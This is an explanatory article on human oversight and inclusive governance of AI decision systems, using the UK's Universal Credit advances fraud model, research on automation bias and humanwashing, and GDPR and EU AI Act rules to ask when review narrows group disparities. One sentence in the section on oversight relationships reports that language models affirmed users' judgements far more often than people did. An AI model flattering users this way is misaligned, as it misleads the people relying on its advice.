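# Human oversight and inclusion as conditions for AI that reduces social disparities

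## What human oversight and inclusive governance mean

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement by which people check, correct or stop an AI system's outputs. Inclusive governance gives affected people, those about whom a system makes or informs decisions, a say in whether and how it is used. The term also covers giving under-represented countries a say. Governments, international agencies and researchers often present both as conditions AI must meet to reduce social disparities, which are differences between social groups in outcomes or in the errors a system makes about them. These conditions matter most where AI informs decisions about whom to hire, investigate, pay or treat.

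A British welfare payment shows the main parts of human oversight. New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot cover their bills while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs these requests through a machine-learning model, a program trained on the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. If the estimate is high, a member of staff reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published in December 2025, this employee does not see the model's score or know that a model referred the request. Staff also receive a sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, mixed in as a control. A claimant whom they turn down can appeal or ask again.

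The employee here is a reviewer, someone who sees a case that an AI system has referred, or the system's advice about it, and may accept or change the result. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The referral triggers a check before payment. In October 2026, DWP told Parliament in a written answer that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). But the approach is spreading. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a trial in which a model picks existing claims for review and staff again make all the decisions.

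### Two claims and what would count against them

DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" against unfair treatment, which is a claim about oversight. Bano and Zowghi (2026), writing for Australia's science agency CSIRO, make a separate claim about participation. They argue that technical repairs to a model are not enough, because people choose what data to collect and how to label it long before the model produces anything, so affected groups need a genuine part in the process. A system can easily have oversight without participation, or participation without oversight. None of the safeguards that DWP lists gives claimants a part in deciding whether or how to use the model, and an appeal lets one person contest one decision without changing the system. A panel of claimants, on the other hand, could endorse a system that runs with no caseworker.

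Calling human oversight or inclusive governance a precondition means that AI will not narrow disparities without it, though it may not be enough on its own. A benefits office with diligent reviewers and a persistent gap between groups is therefore consistent with the claim. A system that narrowed a gap with nobody reviewing its decisions would disprove the claim about oversight, and a system that narrowed a gap even though its engineers consulted nobody would disprove the claim about participation. Because a single such case refutes the strict claim, the more interesting claim is the weaker one that review or participation makes narrowing more likely. Comparisons can test that. If the same system produced the same gap with and without reviewers, or a larger gap with them, that would be evidence against the weaker claim.

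*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, defines "effective" oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This makes it true by definition that effective oversight improves outcomes, so no evidence could count against it. The briefing also lists four conditions, from work by Sterz and colleagues, that an observer can check before looking at any outcome: the reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. Review is nominal when it exists on paper but cannot change outcomes because the reviewer lacks time, information, skill or authority. In the briefing's example, job-centre advisers in Poland could formally override a system that sorted jobseekers into categories of support, but they had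 heavy workloads, little training and, in some offices, managers who discouraged overrides.

### In, on and over the loop

Human oversight is usually described by a person's position in relation to a "loop" of automated decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent accidents; autonomous weapons, where someone must authorise an attack; and machine learning, where people's responses help train the model. Because its origins are so varied, the phrase can cover almost anything. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, human input "at some level", and dismisses it as practically meaningless.

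*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) offers more usable definitions. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews overall results. People who approve decisions start rubber-stamping them when volume is high, people who monitor the system lose attention, and people who review overall results learn late about harm to individuals.

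Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision is made without them, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead anyway. Someone whose signature is required is therefore in the loop however little thought they give it, which is why Baum and Laux deny that being in the loop amounts to oversight. They reserve that word for someone outside the default chain of decisions who has the preparation and the power to intervene. Many writers also count people in the loop as providing oversight, but even under that broader definition, a required signature may involve little thought.

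One system can contain more than one of these arrangements. When DWP's model flags a request, the caseworker acts as a gate. Requests that pass the model and the department's other fraud controls go through automatically, except for those in the control sample. DWP's statement that there is "always a human intervention and decision" is therefore true only for the cases that reach staff. The whole system also undergoes an annual statistical check, after which the department may retrain the model.

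Reviews also differ in timing. Review before a decision takes effect can prevent a harm, whereas a later appeal or audit can only compensate for it or improve future decisions. Baum and Laux point out that even a weekly check counts as review beforehand if the office releases no decision until the check is over. Review beforehand can itself disadvantage the people whom the system singles out. Advances that the model flagged and staff then approved arrived a day later, at the median, than those that no control had stopped. In policing the harm can be much greater. According to the European Union briefing, a person whom a system wrongly identifies as a suspect may already be under arrest when an officer corrects the mistake.

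Reviewers may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, or to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it even when it is better than their own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats the two as opposites and reports that complex tasks and time pressure make over-reliance worse, while public accountability reduces it. DWP guards against automation bias by hiding the score from caseworkers and mixing in control cases. However, reviewers who cannot see why a case was sent to them cannot judge whether the model's reasons were good.

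Selective adherence bears more directly on disparities. The term, which appears in the title of a 2022 paper by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions, means following automated advice more readily when it fits one's stereotypes or preferences. For example, a caseworker reviewing requests flagged by a model might decline foreign applicants after a glance but look for an innocent explanation when the applicant is British. The caseworker's overall override rate could look normal, but the reviews would widen the gap between the two groups even if the model had treated them alike.

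### Measuring a disparity

A disparity can be measured as a gap, which is one group's rate minus another's in percentage points, or as a ratio, which is one rate divided by the other. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, reports ratios. The model was 2.27 times as likely to refer a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national. That ratio could come from referral rates of 1% and 2.27%, a gap of 1.27 points, or from rates of 30% and 68.1%, a gap of 38.1 points. Without the underlying rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the burden is small or large. A disparity can also narrow by one measure and widen by the other. If referral rates of 2% and 5% rise to 20% and 40%, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 2 while the gap grows from 3 points to 20.

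DWP counts a ratio as notable when it falls outside the range 0.80 to 1.25, under the four-fifths rule. It then measures how often staff declined the requests that the model had referred, and treats each refusal as proof that the referral was correct. By this measure, referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, with a ratio of 0.97. But the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination, kept the model running and undertook to retrain it.

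If the model refers one nationality group more than twice as often as another, and reviewers confirm the same share of referrals from each, the first group also faces more than twice as many needless checks per request. This measure of accuracy is also weak because it relies on the decisions of the same reviewers who are meant to guard against the model's errors. If caseworkers were more willing to refuse foreign applicants, their bias would appear in the statistics as model accuracy.

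### How AI widens or narrows a disparity

The most familiar way for AI to widen disparities is by learning from skewed records. DWP's model was trained on the outcomes of earlier requests. In any system of this kind, if staff once checked one group more closely, they found more fraud there, and the model will learn to direct them to that group again. DWP also sends some low-risk cases for checking, which is a partial remedy because it can uncover fraud that the model would miss.

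A model trained on few examples of a group tends to make more mistakes about its members, and the same lack of data can hide those mistakes from an audit. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because too few of the claimants its model flagged had answered the optional equality questions. As a result, nobody can tell from its published figures whether the model treats ethnic groups, or women and men, differently. Bano and Zowghi add that a system can look fair when sex and race are checked separately and still disadvantage a group defined by both.

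The third route is through proxy variables, which stand in for a characteristic the model does not hold. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated loan-servicing system that has no field for sex but guesses it from names. At equal risk of default, accounts that the system took to be women's drew adverse action 6.0 percentage points more often. The researchers deliberately built this effect into the simulation, so it shows how proxies work but not how common the problem is. Leaving a characteristic out of a model therefore gives little assurance that the model's decisions don't depend on it. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined DWP's system in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It accepted, from information it could not publish, that nationality "or similar"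 is not a risk factor in the model. The ratio of 2.27 is compatible with that finding, because other features of a request may be more common among foreign nationals. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether those features predict fraud or merely indicate foreign nationality.

AI can also narrow a gap, depending on what it replaces. Staff who decide by hunch may treat similar cases differently because of a name or an accent. A model applies one rule to everybody, so it reduces disparities if its rule is less skewed than their habits, even when the rule is far from neutral. AI can also provide a service where there was little or none, as when software reads X-rays in a clinic that has no radiologist. The advances system has modestly improved access in a similar way. DWP used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, which was presumably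 hardest on people who were ill or lived far from an office. Most requests that no fraud control stops now lead to payment the same day.

### Degrees of inclusion, and places with little to spare

"Participation" covers arrangements that give affected people very different amounts of power. At the weakest level, an organisation consults them but remains free to ignore them. In the European Union briefing's example, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, and its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. At the next level, affected people share in the design by helping to choose what the model predicts, which data it uses and which errors count as serious. Benefit claimants, for example, may have views on how much a day's delay matters. At the strongest level, they can stop a system, either through a veto or through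 a binding vote on a body that can suspend it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), following EU guidance from 2019, uses the term "human in command" for ultimate authority over a system. The organisation that runs the system usually holds that authority, and affected people share it only at the strongest level. Because consultation gives them no such authority, evidence that it changed nothing is weak evidence against giving people a veto.

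Low-resource settings are the hardest test of both claims. These are places, services or language communities short of staff, specialists, money, infrastructure or data. Examples include a rural clinic without a specialist, an overloaded welfare office in a rich country, and a community whose language has little digital text. Review needs a competent person with time to do it, and participation needs meetings, translators and people who can afford to attend. Requiring a qualified reviewer where there is none may mean offering no service, but waiving the requirement leaves the people with the fewest means of redress under a system that nobody checks.

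Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Argument is useful for finding what a claim assumes, and legal texts establish what institutions must do, but neither shows how reviewers behave. Controlled experiments isolate the effect of advice on a decision, usually with invented cases and low stakes. Field studies record real overrides, but seldom what would have happened without them. Court cases and inquiries document failures in detail but give little idea of how common they are. Clinical trials can measure whether AI support changes care in the places that host them. Interviews and fieldwork help explain why staff follow or ignore a tool, and records of participation show who took part and what they changed, but neither can easily measure the change in a disparity.

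## Arguments for and against relying on a human reviewer

One argument for human review is that a person can consider facts missing from a model's data. Two benefit claimants with the same recorded age, income and work history get the same score, even if one missed an appointment because a child was in hospital. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that this requires human judgement, because a model trained on past cases can only generalise. More detailed records would help, but any two people whose records matched would still get the same score.

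Individual justice can conflict with consistency and non-discrimination, and Binns warns that uneven use of human judgement can create new inequities. Staff might, for example, review the cases of claimants who write fluent letters but decide everyone else's by score. This could widen a disparity even if every exception staff made was deserved.

Some people want a human decision even when it would be no more accurate. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which people regarded algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that European law has embraced such a right and American law is moving the same way, though no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. Human review can also let people answer the case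 against them, but a caseworker who reads the file and never speaks to the claimant hardly gives them a hearing.

Another argument for human review is accountability, since an official can explain a decision and answer for it to a manager or a court. A reviewer can also correct errors, because people can cope with situations that a model wasn't trained on. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a human driver who would steer around a kangaroo at night without ever having seen one. But people get tired and have prejudices, and the reasons they give for a decision may be rationalisations made afterwards.

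A reviewer who serves one of these purposes may fail at another. For example, a courteous hearing could satisfy claimants without correcting any errors. *Humans in the Loop* also warns regulators that adding a person to an automated system creates a hybrid system with problems of its own. Policymakers assume that it combines the strengths of both, an assumption that dates back to a 1951 list of what people and machines each do best.

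### Green's two objections

Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, most of them enacted or proposed laws. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies ask. They are bad at telling when a prediction is wrong, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations of a model's output, which several of the policies recommend, can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Some of this evidence comes from Green's experiments with Chen, and some from systems in use. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

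Another reason to expect human review to fail is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that checking the predictions is harder than the job the staff had before. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) extends the point to general-purpose AI in policing, where the system takes over the analysis. Officers must repeat the work the system was meant to save unless they can tell whether its analysis is right without redoing it, in which case they would not need the system.

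I expect this argument to hold when the reviewer and the model have the same information, but it is weaker when the reviewer knows something the model does not. A caseworker who predicts fraud less accurately than the model overall can still improve on it by overriding only for a good reason, such as a hospital letter, which can be read without repeating the model's calculation. Results from Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than a hundred studies, quoted in *Humanwashing*, fit this mixed picture. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two, with the losses in decision tasks. Combining them reduced performance where the AI outperformed people and improved it elsewhere. These averages measure overall performance, however, and a team that makes more errors in total could still spread them more evenly between groups.

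Green's second objection is that requiring a reviewer makes a flawed tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's own sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed it anyway. Green finds this circular. If the score changes no sentences, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change them, the court should have asked whether it was good enough for that. Austria's public employment service argued similarly, praising its jobseeker algorithm for objectivity and precision and then answering critics by calling it a mere "second opinion".

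This objection would hold even if reviewers were excellent. People who think police should not scan faces in public gain nothing from a reviewer who removes false matches, and the improvement makes their case harder to argue. Green gives examples to support the claim that human review legitimizes such tools, but the examples don't show how many agencies would have dropped a tool if they had been unable to point to a human reviewer.

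### Who takes the blame

Supporters of human review expect it to make someone answerable, but Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person held answerable is often the one with the least control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses it for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation.

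Elish's main examples come from industry and aviation. In 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running, but early press coverage mainly blamed human error.

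Green describes a closer parallel in policing, in which Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief said the investigation had failed, not the technology. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the department's leaders chose to use the system.

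*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than participants who had one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) relates its four conditions for effective oversight to moral responsibility. An office that denies its reviewers information and the power to intervene therefore loses both an effective check and much of the justification for blaming them.

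Blame could also affect disparities directly. A caseworker who approves a fraudulent claim may have to explain it to a manager, while an eligible claimant they refuse may just give up. If so, fear of blame would push reviewers towards refusal, especially for groups they already distrust. Elish's cases do not test this, because none involves decisions about who receives something.

### When a reviewer is only a label

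*Humanwashing* adapts its title from "greenwashing" to describe the use of a human presence to make a system look safe. The paper attributes part of the problem to the word "loop". Robotics has a real loop, in which information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine. A decision about a loan or a benefit has no such return path. "In the loop" then comes closer to its everyday meaning, that someone keeps you informed and doesn't normally expect you to act.

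The paper suggests that anyone who meets the phrase should ask whether the person helps to train the system or takes part in live decisions and, for live decisions, what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. If the reviewer has no evident effect, the phrase is probably humanwashing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes a similar idea, "fictional human oversight", and recommends that organisations replace such claims with explicit tests of reviewing power. A benefits office could run one cheaply by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many its staff find.

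An office may have good reviewers even if it has never measured their effect. The test is also better at measuring error correction than dignity, since a claimant may value a conversation that leaves the decision unchanged. But it is fair to apply the test when an agency says its reviewers protect people against unfair treatment, because that is a claim about effects.

### Proof before adoption

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, not removing reviewers or giving up algorithms. An agency would have to assume that human review does not work until it had evidence otherwise, and it would have to produce that evidence before adopting the tool.

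The agency would first ask whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool can make most decisions that follow fixed rules. People alone should decide when the decision needs discretion and the tool is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and an algorithm may assist them only if rigorous research shows a benefit.

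If the tool passes, the agency tests how people use it, first with laypeople in a laboratory, because such studies are quick, and then with the practitioners who would do the job. It also plans how to monitor the practitioners afterwards, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities. Finally, it publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the tool. Green's model for a city is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to report on a surveillance technology and win the city council's approval before using it. This last stage is a form of inclusive governance, so Green, whose critique of oversight is the best known, is also arguing for more participation.

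Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that the remedy is institutional design, but wants that design to assume that overseers at every level may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Laux borrows six principles from democratic theory: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. The periodical mandate would be a useful addition to Green's scheme because judges' use of risk scores has shifted over time, so a test passed before adoption may be poor evidence of how the same office performs three years later. Laux also notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on reviewers' biases, which matters greatly when the burden of proof decides the outcome.

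Solove and Matsumi (2024) doubt both the argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement and the argument that the two are better together. Their reason is that algorithms change the nature of the decision, which makes it difficult to apply any test based on better decisions. For example, a welfare office might start by asking whether a family needs help but, once it has a score, ask how likely the family is to commit fraud instead. It could become more accurate at answering the new question and still serve the family worse.

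Reversing the burden of proof also favours existing practice. If an office's staff treat groups unequally now, every month of testing prolongs the unequal treatment. Green answers that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its procedures in other ways. This is persuasive for a well-funded welfare department, but it helps much less in a clinic with no radiologist, which has no existing procedure to reform and no practitioners on whom to test the software.

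### Oversight as a set of relationships

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals' ability to oversee an AI system depends on relationships among the professionals who use it, between those users and its developers, and between users and the people affected by their decisions. Drawing on research by Pakarinen and Huising in fields that include radiology and policing, Banks argues that professionals produce expertise by dealing with other people rather than holding it as a fixed possession. On this view, the arguments so far use the wrong unit of analysis, because they mostly concern one reviewer and one machine.

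A risk score that looks precise can give a caseworker less reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. Reviewers also need contact with developers, because a reviewer can often see that a tool goes wrong with one kind of case but cannot change the tool. Professionals who work with developers can repair datasets and help monitor the model, so that an error is fixed once instead of one file at a time.

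The reviewer's relationship with affected people matters to Binns's argument because a reviewer usually learns about the child in hospital from the parent. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human control usually focuses on the professional and neglects the person affected by the decision. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) uses controllability, authority and contestability as three tests of human involvement. People can contest a decision only if they know that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge it and have somewhere effective to take their challenge.

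Banks offers a theory and does not measure whether offices with better relationships make fewer errors. The theory does yield a testable prediction that reviewers who confer with colleagues and speak to claimants should catch more of a model's mistakes than equally trained reviewers who work alone.

### When review narrows a gap

Simple arithmetic shows what reviewers would have to achieve to reduce a disparity. Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects a share *e* of the eligible people in a group, and reviewers catch and reverse a share *c* of those errors. The share still wrongly rejected is *e*(1 − *c*). Let *e* be 10% for group A and 20% for group B.

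| What reviewers do | A wrongly rejected | B wrongly rejected | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| Catch 50% of errors in both groups | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2 |
| Catch 50% in A and 25% in B | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3 |
| Catch 50% in A and 75% in B | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 1 |

If reviewers catch half of the wrongful rejections in each group, they halve the gap between the groups, but a person in group B is still twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. If they catch half in group A but only a quarter in group B, the gap stays the same and the ratio rises to 3. Equal outcomes require reviewers to be better at spotting errors about the group that the model serves worse. This is difficult because the sparse records that lead to a model's errors about a group may also give reviewers little information.

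The share of errors that reviewers catch also depends on which cases reach them. Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects 10% of people in group A and 20% in group B, review happens only on appeal, and reviewers recognise 80% of the errors they see in either group. If 60% of wrongly rejected people in group A appeal and 30% in group B, reviewers catch 48% of the errors in group A and 24% in group B. The error rates fall to 5.2% and 15.2%, so the gap stays at 10 points and the ratio rises from 2 to about 2.9, even though the reviewers are impartial. Green objects to appeals on similar grounds, because many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to use them.

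So far, the example has assumed that reviewers make no mistakes of their own. Suppose they also review the eligible people whom the AI approved, and wrongly reject a share *w* of them. The share of eligible people wrongly rejected becomes *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. With *c* at 50% and *w* at 2% for both groups, 6.8% of group A and 11.6% of group B are wrongly rejected, a gap of 4.8 points. If *w* is 2% for A but 8.5% for B, the shares are 6.8% and 16.8%, and the gap is back at 10 points. Even a small *w* adds many wrongful rejections because it applies to the large majority whom the AI correctly approved. In group A, review increases wrongful rejections overall once *w* passes about 5.6%.

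Some evidence suggests that *w* is above zero and differs between groups. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and that they often decide more harshly about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. An agency could set *w* to zero by letting reviewers overturn rejections but never approvals. It would then have to pay every claim the AI had wrongly approved, which only some services can afford.

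### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

When reviewers are scarce, an obvious way to save their time is to let the AI advise on clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways of handling doubtful cases. Under selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the person decides unaided. Under selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag.

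Both use a threshold for uncertainty, which the paper measures as entropy. If the model gives a probability *p* that an applicant will repay a loan, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100% and peaks at 1 when *p* is 50%. A threshold of 0.9 would select every applicant whose probability is between about 32% and 68%.

A model that abstains when it is unsure, leaving the decision to a human reviewer, may refer some groups more often than others even though the same rule applies to everyone. Groups that lenders excluded in the past have shorter and patchier credit records, so the model is more often unsure about them. Poor calibration, where predicted probabilities don't match actual rates within a group, can add to this disparity. As a result, when two applicants are equally creditworthy, the one from the under-represented group can be sent to a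 human reviewer while the other is not, and then faces a longer wait and depends more on which loan officer handles the file.

Handing uncertain cases to human reviewers can narrow or widen a gap in outcomes, depending on whether the reviewers or the AI make fewer mistakes on those cases. Suppose that uncertain cases make up 10% of eligible applicants in group A and 30% in group B, and that the AI wrongly rejects 5% of the clear cases and 30% of the uncertain ones in both groups. The AI alone then wrongly rejects 7.5% of A and 12.5% of B. If reviewers take over the uncertain cases and wrongly reject 25% of them, the gap falls from 5 percentage points to 4. If they wrongly reject 40%, the gap grows to 7 points, even though they treat both groups alike.

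Sargeant and colleagues doubt that unaided people do better than models. A person is no better able than a model to foresee whether someone will repay a loan or reoffend. They also cite a study by Angelova and colleagues in which most overrides did no better than chance or favoured groups already advantaged. A small minority of decision-makers beat the model, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

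Sargeant and colleagues argue that under the UK's Equality Act 2010, abstention risks being indirect discrimination, which is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A lender would have to explain why it had not chosen something less harmful, such as recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups or flagging predictions as uncertain. They consider flags easier to defend because everybody goes through the same process and the prediction remains available. However, a loan officer may read "uncertain" as "risky" and refuse an applicant whom the model, on balance, would have accepted. Sargeant and colleagues work from legal doctrine and hypothetical cases, and they leave open whether flags lead to better decisions in practice.

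## What laws require of reviewers and of consultation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions mainly when no human reviews them. Since 2018, Article 22 has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them just as seriously. Refusing a loan or stopping a benefit would normally qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards.

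Because of the word "solely", an organisation can avoid Article 22 by putting a person between the score and the outcome. To stop this from becoming a formality, European privacy regulators' 2018 guidelines count a person as involved only if they consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged overrides might not have met that standard.

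In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a different way of avoiding the rule in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weightings secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. Under that argument, neither company would have had to explain the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

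The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Article 22 can therefore apply to the scoring agency even when a bank employee signs the refusal. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to meet this test. The case also concerned two separate companies. Where one welfare agency both runs the model and employs the reviewers, the more natural question is whether the reviewers' involvement is meaningful.

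In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber about €825 million under Article 22 and a related duty to inform people, as the European Data Protection Board reported. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could end a driver's access permanently. The regulator objected that nobody had reviewed these decisions first. Its investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, so some drivers waited years for the ruling, which Uber plans to appeal. The fine does not show how many drivers would have kept their accounts if someone had reviewed their cases.

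### Reviewers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most AI for hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A developer can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

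Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest goal because even training does not eliminate this bias. The article does not mention selective adherence, which is more likely than automation bias to widen a disparity.

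Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt policing, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are close to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, but the article sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. Articles 14 and 26 also do not generally require a person to approve individual decisions, so it can be enough to have a person "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene.

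Neither article requires a deployer to find out how many errors its reviewers catch. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* criticises both laws for paying too little attention to the quality of review, and calls for continuous, rigorous assessment of whether human control works. Green would require agencies to produce such evidence before they adopt a tool. An agency can comply with Article 26 by appointing well-trained reviewers with real authority, even if their decisions leave a disparity unchanged.

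### When the high-risk duties begin

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force six days before that date, postponed them. The duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The amendment's preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

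If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed, so a welfare office that installs a risk-scoring system in 2027 could run it for almost three years before the law requires it to appoint a competent reviewer. Private lenders and employers have no such deadline and could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely. Providers may also go on selling further copies of the same model.

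The amendment also weakened Article 4, which originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 will still require trained reviewers for high-risk systems once it applies.

On the other hand, the amendment makes it easier to measure disparities. Article 4a allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act previously allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. An agency that wanted to know whether its reviewers treat ethnic groups differently would now have a clearer legal basis for checking, but the permission does not require deployers to check.

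### Who must be heard

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, even though hiring tools are on the high-risk list. The deployer must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they face, describe how people will oversee the system, and set out what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies the authority that supervises the market.

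The article does not require the deployer to consult those groups. Consultation appears only in recital 96, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties of its own. Under that recital, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required deployers other than small businesses to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond. The final Act left out this requirement, and the 2026 amendment did not restore it. The amendment simplified the paperwork, with a questionnaire template and permission to reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment.

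The older GDPR is firmer on consultation. Under Article 35, an organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data must carry out an impact assessment and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. The organisation can decide that consultation is inappropriate, and it can protect commercial secrets and security, but it has to consider whether to consult. A welfare office that consulted claimants under the GDPR could reuse the results in its AI Act assessment, though neither law obliges it to change anything in response.

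EU law requires more for people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, give them the authority to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. That protection addresses the concern that reviewers who fear blame will agree with the system.

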